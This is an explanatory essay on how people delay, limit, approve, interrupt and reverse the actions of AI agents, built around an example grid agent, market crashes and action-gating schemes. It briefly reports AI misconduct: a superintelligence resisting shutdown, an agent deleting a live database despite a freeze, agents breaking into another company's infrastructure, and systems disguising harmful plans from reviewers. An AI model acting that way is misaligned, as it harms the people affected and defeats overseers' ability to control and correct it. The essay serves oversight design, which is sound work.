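# Delaying, limiting and stopping a superintelligent AI system

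## What it means to delay, limit or stop an AI system

People can restrain an AI system by controlling what happens between its decisions and their effects. They can make it wait, confine it, require a person to approve its actions, interrupt it or undo what it did. Most debate about these measures concerns superintelligence, an AI system that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. But the measures also apply to much weaker systems, and an ordinary case shows most clearly how they differ.

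Suppose a grid company asks an AI system to reduce how much electricity its network loses. The system designs a plan to take some lines out of service, push more current through others, and adjust the protective devices at forty substations. It has access to the accounts that the company's engineers use to make such changes, so it could carry out the whole plan in under a minute. The plan may be excellent, but it may also contain a mistake that will only show on the first hot afternoon, or serve some goal the company never intended.

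The company could impose a delay, which is an enforced wait between the system's decision and its action. The company's control software might hold every change for three days and then apply it. Nobody has to approve the change, so if nobody reads the plan during those three days, the delay only postpones it. A scope limit restricts what the system can reach or change, whatever it decides. The system's accounts might give it access to only four of the forty substations, or the control software might reject any load above a fixed ceiling. Within those limits, the system still acts immediately and without review.

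Human approval means that an engineer must sign off on the AI system's plan before it is carried out. This does not guarantee a real delay or a limit on scope, because she may sign after ten seconds and the plan may cover the whole country. Her signature also gives her no way to interrupt the plan once it is under way.

Stopping an AI system means interrupting it while it is running, which can mean anything from slowing it or withdrawing its permissions to shutting it down completely. Suppose a power company's AI system is changing the settings at forty substations, and an operator sees trouble after the twentieth and cancels the system's accounts. Half the substations now have new settings and half have old ones, a mixture that nobody designed and that could be worse than having all old or all new settings. Reversal, which means putting back what the system changed, would fix the mixture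 if somebody kept a copy of the old settings. But if the company restores them without stopping the system, the system may make the same change again a minute later. Restoring the settings also won't repair a transformer that has burnt out.

Whoever stops an AI system also needs a trigger, the evidence or event that justifies the stop, such as an odd frequency reading or a login at three in the morning. The halt must also end in a safe state, in which the system and whatever depends on it do no further harm. The European Union's AI Act requires that high-risk systems be able to halt in a safe state, but in *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) criticizes such provisions for rarely settling what counts as one.

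### Agents, models and the programs around them

The grid system is an agent, an AI system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks through tools such as code, accounts and browsers. It need not be a superintelligence, because the word "agent" refers to what a system can do by itself with the access it has, not to how good its thinking is compared with ours. Even a brilliant system can only offer advice if it has no accounts, and a mediocre agent can black out a city if it has the company's passwords.

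Some critics doubt that "smarter than humans" means anything. The technology writer Kevin Kelly has argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so nobody can rank minds on one scale. The computer scientist Stuart Russell answered in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) that a machine could exceed people on every dimension that matters, and that the argument fails even without that assumption. By Kelly's reasoning, humans are not smarter than chimpanzees, because chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory, yet the survival of chimpanzees depends on humans. Russell seems right that the objection doesn't remove the practical worry. But it does make it harder to say when a system has become superintelligent, since a system may be far ahead of people in mathematics and behind them in judgment.

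A typical current agent is built around a language model, a very large set of numbers used to turn one piece of text into another. The model cannot operate other software directly and has no passwords. When the grid agent changes a setting, the model outputs a line of text requesting the change, such as "set the limit on line 14 to 900 megawatts". An ordinary computer program reads that line, checks that it matches a tool the agent is allowed to use, attaches the company's credentials and sends the command to the control software. The program then returns the result to the model as text, and the model outputs its next request. This repeats until the task ends.

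Engineers call the program around a model a harness or scaffold, and the same model can run in more than one. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had its own harness when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up a different one. Perez describes agents more broadly, as assemblies of models, sensors, tools, credentials, cloud infrastructure and human users. He concludes that stopping an agent at one point may leave its activity running at another.

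This division of labour lets the company restrain the AI system from outside the model. The company can put the three-day queue in the harness and the load ceiling in the control software. It can cut off the agent at the account system or at the building's power supply. Each of these is an external check if it works whether or not the AI system cooperates. Alternatively, the company can depend on the system being corrigible, meaning disposed to accept correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating the people who order it. A company would like to have both, but only an external check still offers protection if the company is wrong about the system's goals.

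Whether a check is external depends on who can alter it. If the agent can rewrite its own harness, a queue inside that harness gives no protection, even if a diagram shows it as separate. Checks can also share a weakness. If one administrator's account can empty the queue, raise the ceiling and block the cut-off, whoever obtains that account can defeat all three. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning a single event or weakness that defeats several safeguards at once. The system's writing can also influence the people who read it, and passwords don't prevent that. The engineer who must sign the plan, for example, will probably read the system's own explanation of why she should.

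### In, on and out of the loop

Three common phrases describe a person's role while a system works. With a human in the loop, an action does not happen until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene.

The first two arrangements differ in what happens when the person does nothing. If the engineer goes to lunch, the substations keep their old settings when she is in the loop but get the new ones when she is on the loop.

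An AI system can act too fast for the person supervising it to intervene. The grid agent needs less than a minute for all forty substations. If the engineer needs five minutes to understand an alarm, she is on the loop according to the company's manual but out of it in practice. With the three-day queue in place, she has time to read the plan and veto it. Requiring her approval can also become less effective if there are too many requests. An engineer who receives three hundred a day may start to sign without reading, and the company then has a human in the loop who adds little oversight.

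It can be reasonable to leave humans "out of the loop." Power grids already contain automatic relays that disconnect a faulty line within a fraction of a second, and no sensible engineer would want to approve each disconnection. People accept this because a relay does one narrow thing under conditions that engineers set in advance, and this tight limit on its scope substitutes for human approval. An agent that can write its own plan and has access to forty substations has no comparable limit.

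### Stopping a system and pausing development

Public debate often confuses stopping a system that is already running with pausing or slowing the development of new and more capable systems. If every laboratory stopped training models, the grid agent would still continue working through the rest of its substations. Laboratories could still build the agent's successor after the company shut it down.

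There were examples of each in 2026. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so, according to Perez, it withdrew both models from everyone and did not fully restore them until 1 July. That order restricted access to finished models. The following month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies called for an international capacity to pace the development of automated AI research. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed outside evaluators embedded in the companies and coordinated checks on capability, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed his proposal the same day. Perez objects that proposals about pace do not explain how anyone would stop a system already in operation.

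An AI system may need to be stopped before it is released, because companies run agents while they are still developing and testing them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company, during an internal test.

### From Turing's remark to the "kill switch"

People have talked about cutting the power for about as long as they have seriously discussed thinking machines. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, raised the idea in a BBC radio talk in May 1951. He suggested that people might keep intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", though even then they should "as a species, feel greatly humbled". In another talk from around that year he said he expected machines eventually to take control, and scholars still disagree about how much of this he meant as satire. By 1960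 the American mathematician Norbert Wiener was worrying about machines that act too fast for people to correct them. Russell reported in 2019 that "we can always just switch it off" was perhaps the most common response among AI researchers to worries about superintelligence. He replied that a superintelligent system would have foreseen the switch and taken steps against it, because it cannot achieve its objective once it is turned off. By September 2026 the switch had returned as a policy proposal under the name "kill switch", with a bill before the US Congress and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark floating a mandatory version.

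The experts Hall interviewed for *What even is an AI kill switch?* disagreed about whether the term "kill switch" is helpful. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, said that shutting off a system locally is technically trivial, because "you literally unplug a cable", but that doing so globally is almost impossible. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School preferred to speak of an ecosystem of actions that stop, isolate or safely degrade a system, and thought such measures hopeless for a company that had not settled its policies beforehand. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, rejected the metaphor as reductive because so many technologies are interconnected.

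Vermeer and Baker disagree less than they seem to, because they are describing different cases. Pulling the cable, as Vermeer suggests, works when one company owns the servers and knows which of them run the system. Baker is considering the case where neither is true. The grid company might be in either position. It can unplug its own machines, but if it rents the model from a supplier, the servers running it are in someone else's building.

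### How capable AI systems are in late 2026

As of December 2026, researchers do not agree that any existing system is a superintelligence, and most of the argument is about how far off one is. The strongest models are impressive. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached the top of a widely used independent index in November, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The same article reports that GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that OpenAI restricts to approved security customers, found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. But GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 17 November, answered only 62.5% of the questions on a test of financial and data analysis correctly on all five attempts, according to company figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). It failed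 at least once on the other 37.5%, which is too often for an operator to hand over forty substations to it.

Tests of ordinary work point the same way. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, where the tests took place. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, though the six included the two models at the top of its capability index. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended METR's long-running measurement of "time horizons", which rates models by how long their tasks take human testers. The models kept improving on tasks where a computer can check success, but they did less well on tasks that need judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that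 METR's staff found none of the evaluations that the models designed useful, and that the models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. This is a concern for the grid company because it suggests an agent that is more dependable at issuing a correct command than at choosing which command to issue.

The case for expecting superintelligence soon rests largely on the speed of AI progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on an eleven-week study of how much AI was accelerating the company's research. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on the company's benchmark index at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of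 AI, though this estimate is very uncertain. People still directed the work and used the models mainly as assistants, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon grow. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate the real improvement, although further automation could make the estimate too low, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported.

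Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance of a mass-casualty disaster or the overthrow of a government within six months. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collected these forecasts and noted that the consensus even among people who fear such outcomes is that they are a few years away, and that many of their premises remain hotly contested.

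*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, disputes popular extrapolations of AI progress using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Naam argues that real research work is messier than benchmarks and that the tasks AI can finish there are far shorter. At an 80% success rate, the length of task that AI could handle inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. But METR's most striking evidence concerns Anthropic, and Naam uses little or no data from that company, which has not released comparable detail. METR did see Anthropic's data, but it disclosed that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Anthropic fits Naam's pattern. According to Mother Jones, Cotra, though alarmed, agreed that the debate most urgently needs far more and better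 concrete evidence.

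## The argument for a delay before action

People can lose control of a machine because they are slower than it is. Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) is the classic statement of this worry. A driver with excellent brakes can still hit a wall if he doesn't react in time. Wiener observed that machines already worked faster than people at some tasks, so people might not understand what a machine was doing until long after it had finished, when their criticism would be too late to matter.

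He thought the difficulty was as much a lack of information as a lack of power. Someone with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles but can't stand up because he can't sense his body's position. An operator with a working off switch may be just as helpless if the machine processes data faster than he can follow, since "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

Wiener concluded that if we use a machine whose action is "so fast and irrevocable that we have not the data to intervene", we had better be quite sure that we have given it the purpose we really want. He did not recommend a delay, but the argument for one follows from his conclusion. If we can't be sure of the purpose, we shouldn't let the machine act so fast and irrevocably.

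Arthur Samuel of IBM replied to Wiener in *Science* that September. Samuel had written a program that learned to play checkers. Wiener had cited such programs as evidence that machines escape their makers' control, because they could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice. "A machine is not a genie", Samuel answered (the passage is reprinted in shortened form in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He wrote that a machine has no will and, apart from occasional malfunctions, puts out only what people have put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Samuel never softened this view. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and Samuel (1981), in comments drafted after Wiener's death, described the later warnings as an "almost paranoid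 obsession with the dangers of automation".

Samuel was restating the assumption that Wiener had set out to reject, that a machine can only give back what people put into it. Even if Samuel was right, the danger Wiener described remains, because it never required a machine with a will of its own. One of Wiener's examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The factory does exactly what its owner asked, and the owner may go bankrupt on unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Samuel's reply is also harder to apply to current AI systems, because nobody writes a language model's rules line by line. Engineers train the model on examples and then test it to find out what it does.

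### Five premises

Put in its modern form, the argument for delay needs five claims:

1. Nobody can be sure that the system's goals are the ones people meant it to have.
2. Nobody can undo some of the acts open to it.
3. Such an act can do its harm before people detect anything wrong.
4. A delay between the decision and the act gives people a real chance to catch the harm.
5. That chance is worth what the delay costs.

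All five have to hold. If people can't recognise the harm during the wait, or if the disadvantages of waiting are too great, a delay is the wrong remedy, even though the danger is just as real.

We can never be sure of anyone's goals, but a good record may justify less trust in an AI system than in a surgeon. A hospital lets a surgeon operate because she has passed her exams and her earlier patients did well. An AI system may have made ten thousand good decisions, but that record only covers the conditions in which somebody collected it. The grid company's agent can also make the same mistake at forty substations in under a minute, whereas a surgeon operates on one patient at a time.

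The reply does show that uncertainty about goals is a weak argument for a delay by itself. If any doubt justified a delay, no person or machine could ever act promptly. The argument gets stronger the more that could go wrong and the faster it could happen.

### Twenty minutes in May 2010

The best-documented cases of harm at machine speed come from financial markets. The programs involved were ordinary software following fixed rules, not AI agents, so they are a fair test of Samuel's view that a machine only carries out its programmers' intentions.

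On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within half an hour. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the US futures and share regulators, the CFTC and SEC, reconstructs this "flash crash". At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Officials identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, according to a press account in the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010).

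The fund had set the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. In an earlier sale of this size, the same company's staff had entered some orders by hand, and its programs had taken price and time into account. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours in that sale and twenty minutes in this one.

Volume was a bad guide to how much the market could absorb. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell very quickly, bought many of the first contracts and then traded them back and forth among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. The fund's program sold faster as volume rose. Standing offers to buy fell to less than 1% of their level that morning, and the futures price fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. Duffy (2010), testifying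 to the US Senate for CME, the exchange where the contracts traded, described a drop of 12.75 points, or more than 1%, in about half a second.

At 2:45:28 the exchange's software stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Some of the pressure to sell eased, buyers came back, and the price soon began to recover. The fund's program kept selling into the rising market until about 2:51.

The strangest prices came afterwards, in individual shares. Many trading firms had set their systems to pause after a sharp price move so that staff could check what was happening. Some of those firms then withdrew from the market, and there were no genuine buyers or sellers for some shares. Many trades went through at a penny or less, or at prices as high as $100,000. A pause had just rescued the futures market, but the exchange had imposed it on everybody at once, whereas these firms paused one by one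 while other people's orders kept arriving.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The flash crash has no simple cost per minute, since most prices recovered the same afternoon. The figure is much clearer for Knight Capital, an American brokerage that lost over $460 million on positions it built up in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, or roughly $10 million a minute.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives the agency's findings, which Knight neither admitted nor denied. Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its customers' orders to the exchanges, and a technician missed one. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders happened to switch it on. The function had originally counted the shares bought and stopped when an order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter elsewhere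 in 2005 and never retested the function. As a result, the server kept sending orders for customers who already had their shares, turning 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

Speed was only part of the reason nobody stopped it sooner. Ninety-seven automatic emails mentioning the error had reached Knight's staff before the market opened at 9:30, the first at about 8:01. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When trading began, senior staff saw large positions building up in one account, but they could not quickly tell where these came from because the account collected positions from several sources. Their monitoring screen lagged when trading was heavy, gave no alarms and did not display the limits it was meant to help enforce.

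Knight also had no instructions telling its engineers when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. They tried to find the fault while the system kept sending orders. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which switched on the old function there too and made the problem worse.

Knight's staff therefore noticed that something was wrong long before they understood it. This matches Wiener's ataxia almost exactly, because they had a brake but lacked the information they needed to use it. The claim that harm can outrun detection also needs revising, since at Knight the harm outran diagnosis. A delay is long enough only if it allows time for both.

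One could object that software can do the detecting instead of people. It can react within milliseconds, as it did when it triggered the exchange's five-second pause. At Knight, the account where the positions built up had a limit of $2 million, but nobody had connected that limit to anything that could block an order. Knight ended up with positions of about $6.65 billion, and at the average pace it built them, it would have passed $2 million in less than a second. An automatic limit might therefore have done far more good than people watching screens. But somebody has to know beforehand what to measure, and it is much harder to write a threshold for a harmful plan that looks useful than for a dollar amount.

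The case for delay covers only acts that nobody can reverse at a tolerable cost, because much damage that looks permanent is merely expensive to repair. After the flash crash, for example, the exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades that had taken place at prices at least 60% away from their earlier values. They could do this because the trades were entries in records that they had the authority to change. But a hospital cannot reverse a patient's death, and Knight still had to bear its loss.

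### Whether halts and limits work

Regulators responded to the flash crash partly by making more pauses automatic. The SEC announced circuit breakers that halt trading in any S&P 500 company's shares after a sharp price move. In 2012 it approved a scheme called limit up-limit down, which blocks trades outside a band of prices, according to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*. Older rules, adopted after the crash of 1987, halt the whole market. For most of the day, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 from the previous close stops trading for 15 minutes, as does a 13% fall. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. These rules halted the market four times in March 2020, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

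Some evidence suggests that halts and limits on single shares help. Hughes, Ritter and Zhang, in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Extraordinary Transitory Volatility*, counted large price moves that soon reversed, as they do in a flash crash. They found fewer under limit up-limit down than before single shares had any such protection, and some evidence that it worked better than the circuit breakers. Other things about the markets also changed between these periods, so the comparison can't show that the rules caused the whole improvement.

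The rules were severely tested on 24 August 2015. The most heavily traded fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell by more than 5% before the market opened, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). Exchanges halted trading in more than 1,200 shares and exchange-traded funds, according to Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016). In *Traders, Start Your Engines*, ICI, a trade body for investment funds, credited the post-2010 rules with moderating the shock but complained that exchanges had no common procedure for restarting trading after a halt. FactSet, a financial data company, pointed to an SEC finding that 60% of the halts came while prices were rising from their lows, which meant that those halts interrupted a recovery.

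The length of a pause matters as well. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, members of the regulators' advisory committee said the five-second stop had worked well in 2010 but might be too short if a big news event broke. Trading computers can send new orders within five seconds, but a person can't find out in that time whether a bank has failed.

Limits that apply before a trade have a different record. In November 2010 the SEC adopted a rule requiring brokers to have automatic controls that block erroneous orders and orders above preset financial thresholds. The rule applied to Knight on the day of its disaster, and Knight's compliance review had concluded that the firm met it. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million, in its first case under the rule. Because the limit that mattered was missing, the case is evidence that companies can believe they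 have a safeguard when they only have paperwork about one, not that such limits fail.

None of these measures is quite a delay before action. A trading halt interrupts something already under way, and a limit on orders restricts scope. The closest either case came to a delay was at Knight, which began installing the new code in stages on 27 July, several days before it was due to be used. During those days, anyone who compared the eight servers could have found the one the technician had missed, but Knight had assigned nobody to check. The SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring a simple double-check could have prevented the episode. This supports the claim that a delay offers a real chance to catch harm, provided someone competent is assigned to look for it.

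### What a delay is worth

Whether that chance justifies its cost depends on how often the AI system's actions are harmful, how much each harm costs, and what share of the harmful actions reviewers catch. Suppose one in every 10,000 actions is harmful, each harm costs $1 billion, and reviewers catch half of the harmful actions during the delay. The expected saving is then $500 million per 10,000 actions, or $50,000 per action.

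If *p* is the chance that an action is harmful, *q* is the share of harmful actions that reviewers catch and *H* is the loss from each harmful action, the delay prevents an average loss of *p* × *q* × *H* per action. The delay is worth imposing only if it causes a smaller loss than that, including the reviewers' salaries and whatever people lose by getting the benefits of good actions late.

The grid company's queue delays its agent's plan by three days. If the plan would save $10,000 of electricity a day, the wait costs $30,000, not counting the reviewers' pay, and passes the test. If the plan would save $20,000 a day, the wait costs $60,000 and fails.

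Passing the test doesn't make three days the right length, though. Reviewers probably find the obvious mistakes early. Suppose they catch 40% of harms on the first day, 48% by the end of the second and 50% by the end of the third:

| Length of delay | Harms caught | Average saving | Cost of waiting | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 40% | $40,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| 2 days | 48% | $48,000 | $20,000 | $28,000 |
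| 3 days | 50% | $50,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 |

All three delays are better than none, but the company gains most from the shortest. The third day of waiting costs $10,000 and saves only $2,000. Someone who opposes a long delay may therefore have no objection to a short one.

Reviewers can also block good actions. If they block one good action in every hundred, and each is worth $1 million, those mistakes cost about $10,000 per action. That offsets a fifth of the $50,000 saving, not including the cost of waiting.

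The catch rate is the least well-supported number in the calculation. If reviewers recognise only one harm in a hundred, the saving drops from $50,000 to $1,000. If they recognise none, the company pays for a delay that saves nothing and may give it false confidence. The overall rate can also hide the most important failure, because reviewers might catch every accidental harm and miss every harm that a system had disguised. If the two kinds were equally common, the catch rate would be 50%, but the company would have no protection against a system with harmful goals. Reviewers may not be able to judge a superintelligence's plans, and nobody yet has evidence that they would catch half of its harms, as the calculation assumes.

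### Losses nobody recovers from

The calculation also assumes that somebody survives each harm and carries on, but some harms would leave no survivors. Suppose a bet on the roll of a die triples your savings on any number from one to five and takes everything on a six. Each roll multiplies your money by 2.5 on average, so anyone who looks only at averages should keep betting everything they own. After twenty rolls, the chance of having anything left is below 3%.

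An AI system that acts thousands of times a day resembles that player if even one of its possible mistakes is final. If each action independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harm in 10,000 unreviewed actions is about 63%. A review that catches half of the harmful actions lowers this to about 39%. Over 50,000 actions, the chance is about 99% without review and 92% with it.

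The average saving stays at $50,000 per action, but a delay is worth more than that when it might prevent a loss that would end everything else. Even so, a delay that catches half of such losses is far from good enough, because over enough actions it mostly postpones the disaster. People who fear unrecoverable harm should want a much higher catch rate, far fewer dangerous actions, or a limit that rules those actions out.

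### What waiting costs

Delay can itself do harm. If the grid agent correctly predicts that a line will overload this afternoon, a three-day queue will hold back its fix until after the blackout. The same problem arises on a larger scale when a system designs a vaccine during an epidemic. A company that waits may also lose its market to a rival that doesn't.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the most careful argument about the benefits lost through delay, and his conclusion depends on whose benefits count. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003) he considered all the people who might live if humanity spread through the universe, and concluded that every year of technological delay wastes an enormous amount of possible happiness. He still favored safety over speed, because the future could last so long that, on a utilitarian view, cutting the risk of permanent catastrophe by one percentage point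 would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

Bostrom came closer to recommending speed in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which considers people who are already alive. They will die of ageing and disease unless medicine improves greatly, so he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Under many of his assumptions, even a high chance of catastrophe is worth accepting. This is a serious objection to long pauses in development, though it assumes that a superintelligence would extend lives a great deal. It is a much weaker objection to delaying a finished system's actions. For many of the cases he modelled, Bostrom favoured reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He also warned that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

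Answering the enthusiasts of 1960, Wiener wrote that even someone who believes science serves human ends cannot always justify "the naive assumption that the faster we rush ahead" with new powers, the better. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle how long to wait, which the people who would benefit from a cure can fairly ask.

The question can at least be set out for a particular decision. Suppose an AI system designs a treatment that would save 1,000 lives a day, so that a thirty-day review would lead to 30,000 deaths. Suppose the treatment might also have a hidden flaw that would kill 10 million people before anyone noticed, and that reviewers would catch such a flaw half the time. If the chance of the flaw is one in a hundred, the review would save 50,000 lives on average, which is more than the 30,000 lost to the delay. If the chance is one in a thousand, the review would save only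 5,000 on average, and the delay would do more harm than good.

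## Which actions should wait

A company needs to delay some of its AI system's actions so that people can check them first, but if it delays every action, it will soon have no use for the system. The grid company's agent may read a thousand meters before it proposes one change. If every reading had to wait three days, the plan would be out of date before the agent finished it. So somebody has to decide which actions may happen at once and which must wait, before anyone knows which of them will do harm.

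Perhaps only a few actions need to wait. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 actions that agents took using the company's models. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where undoing things is unusually easy. Anthropic's model Claude rated the actions, and it rated each one alone, without seeing the combined effect of a series of them.

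### Four rules and what each gets wrong

The most obvious rule is to delay any action that nobody can undo. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a proposal for the use of AI in software security, ranks reversibility above every other test because it "converts an error into a cost". If a grid company can restore a setting within an hour, a mistake usually wastes an hour of electricity.

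But whether an act can be reversed depends on the surroundings as much as on the act. Ghanem describes an agent on a programming platform that deleted a live database in 2025, despite a declared freeze on changes. The agent could not undo this, and the data came back only because the platform had kept a snapshot. The rule also stops some harmless acts and lets through some harmful ones. Nobody can unsend an email, but most emails do no damage. A company can take down a confidential file that it published by mistake, but it can't make people forget what they read.

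Sorting actions by the size of the possible harm would let the harmless email through, but someone has to estimate the harm beforehand. Knight Capital's $460 million loss began with a routine software installation, which most people would have rated as minor. Raters who consider the worst conceivable outcome will delay almost everything, since even a wrong meter reading could contribute to a blackout. If they consider the usual outcome instead, they will miss the rare disasters the delay is meant to prevent.

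A company could instead delay only actions that have effects outside the company. This has some moral appeal, because a company can accept risks for itself that it has no right to impose on others. But the rule would let an agent wipe the company's internal records immediately, while delaying one that publishes tomorrow's weather forecast. It would also do little to help the grid company decide which actions should wait, because almost every change to a power line affects customers.

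The last rule is to delay any action that is new. It must also cover familiar actions in new conditions, because raising the load on a power line may work fifty times in April and still fail on the first hot day of July. Conditions always differ somewhat, so somebody has to decide which differences matter. A strict version of the rule would also delay most original ideas, which are the main reason for wanting a superintelligence.

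Each rule fails in different cases, so it makes sense to combine them. Ghanem considers reversibility and the size of the harm, and also asks whether there is time for a person to review the act, whether a reliable check exists that is independent of the system, and whether an adversary could influence the information the system acts on. The system may act entirely alone only if undoing the act is automatic and fast, the harm would be small, an independent check exists and adversaries have little influence. When there is time for review, a person must approve any act that could cause large harm or is hard to undo. If nobody can check the result and a mistake would be serious, the system may only give advice.

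How much a check helps depends heavily on how independent it is. Suppose an AI system makes a mistake in 10% of its plans, and a second AI system that reviews them misses 10% of mistakes. If their errors are unrelated, 1% of plans contain a mistake that gets through. If both systems learned from the same data and miss the same mistakes, the figure could be close to 10%.

Ghanem's scheme is sensible, but he supports it only with argument and reports no experiment. He leaves each organisation to define "high" and "low", and he warns that physical systems, which would include power grids, would need separate treatment because actions there are often impossible to reverse.

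### What the system may do at once

Some acts can't wait for a person to approve them, so Ghanem proposes that someone accountable decide in advance what the system may do at machine speed and within what bounds, then audit a sample of those acts afterwards. He calls this an "action envelope", and every act inside it must be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate. Every other act waits for approval. If an act can neither fit inside the envelope nor wait for approval, the system may not do it.

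The grid company's operations director might let the agent lower the load limit on any of four lines by up to 10% for an hour, after which the control software restores the old limit. Only she can expand this permission, and the company records her name when she does.

Ghanem's description allows only reversible acts, but his detailed rules also allow an urgent, irreversible act if there is an independent check. Allowing only reversible acts is safer when a system's goals are in doubt, because an independent check can be wrong, and a reversible act can still be undone once the mistake is found.

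Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a gate that puts such rules into practice. The software around the agent first checks each action against a list of forbidden acts and blocks it if it is on the list. The software then checks a list of allowed acts, which go ahead at once. Anything on neither list goes to a person by default, including acts that nobody foresaw. Checking the forbidden list first prevents a broad permission from overriding a prohibition.

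The gate depends on sorting each action correctly, and small error rates have large effects when dangerous actions are rare. Suppose an agent takes 5,000 actions a day and 0.8% of them, or 40, are irreversible. Software that recognises 99% of the reversible ones still sends about 50 of them to the engineer. If it also misses one irreversible action in twenty, she receives 38 requests that deserve her attention and 50 that don't, and two irreversible actions a day go ahead without her approval. Adding more rules may reduce these errors, but Huang and Zhou note that very fine distinctions become a maintenance burden. Very coarse ones block safe actions, and too many requests lead people to approve by reflex.

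Engineers can also reduce the number of actions that need sorting. Under the principle of least privilege, a system gets only the access that its current task requires, and only for as long as the task lasts. An agent that compares meter readings doesn't need an account that can change a setting. Huang and Zhou recommend several layers of such limits, on the files a system can open, the networks it can reach, the number of requests it can make and the money it can spend. They think the main difficulty is finding the tightest limits that still let the agent finish its work. Access also tends to build up, since an engineer who grants an extra permission for an urgent job has little reason to remove it afterwards.

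### A day with the grid agent

Here is how the gate might treat one day's work:

| Time | What the agent tries to do | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:00 | Read the night's meter data and draft a report | Allow | It changes nothing on the network |
| 07:30 | Lower the load limit on line 14 by 5% for an hour | Allow | It is within the director's range, and the old limit returns automatically |
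| 09:15 | Email a neighbouring grid operator about a shared line | Ask | Nobody can unsend it, and it reaches another company |
| 11:00 | Change the protective settings at one substation | Ask, then wait three days | A mistake may only show during a fault |
| 14:10 | Cut power to a district to relieve an overloaded line | Ask | It could harm people and is outside the range |
| 16:00 | Delete old copies of settings to free up storage | Forbid | The company needs them to reverse other changes |
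| 17:30 | Raise its own 10% limit to 15% | Forbid | Only the director may change the range |

The email waits ten minutes until the engineer reads it, a delay that does little harm and probably achieves little. Three of the four rules would allow the deletion at 16:00, because it is internal, looks harmless and happens every month. But without the deleted copies, none of the other changes can be safely reversed.

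The hardest decision comes at 14:10. If the engineer doesn't answer within four minutes, the agent does nothing and an automatic relay disconnects the line, perhaps leaving more people without power than the agent's plan would have. The director could have avoided this by authorizing the agent in advance to disconnect, without waiting for approval, factories that accept interruptions in return for cheaper electricity.

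### When waiting helps the attacker

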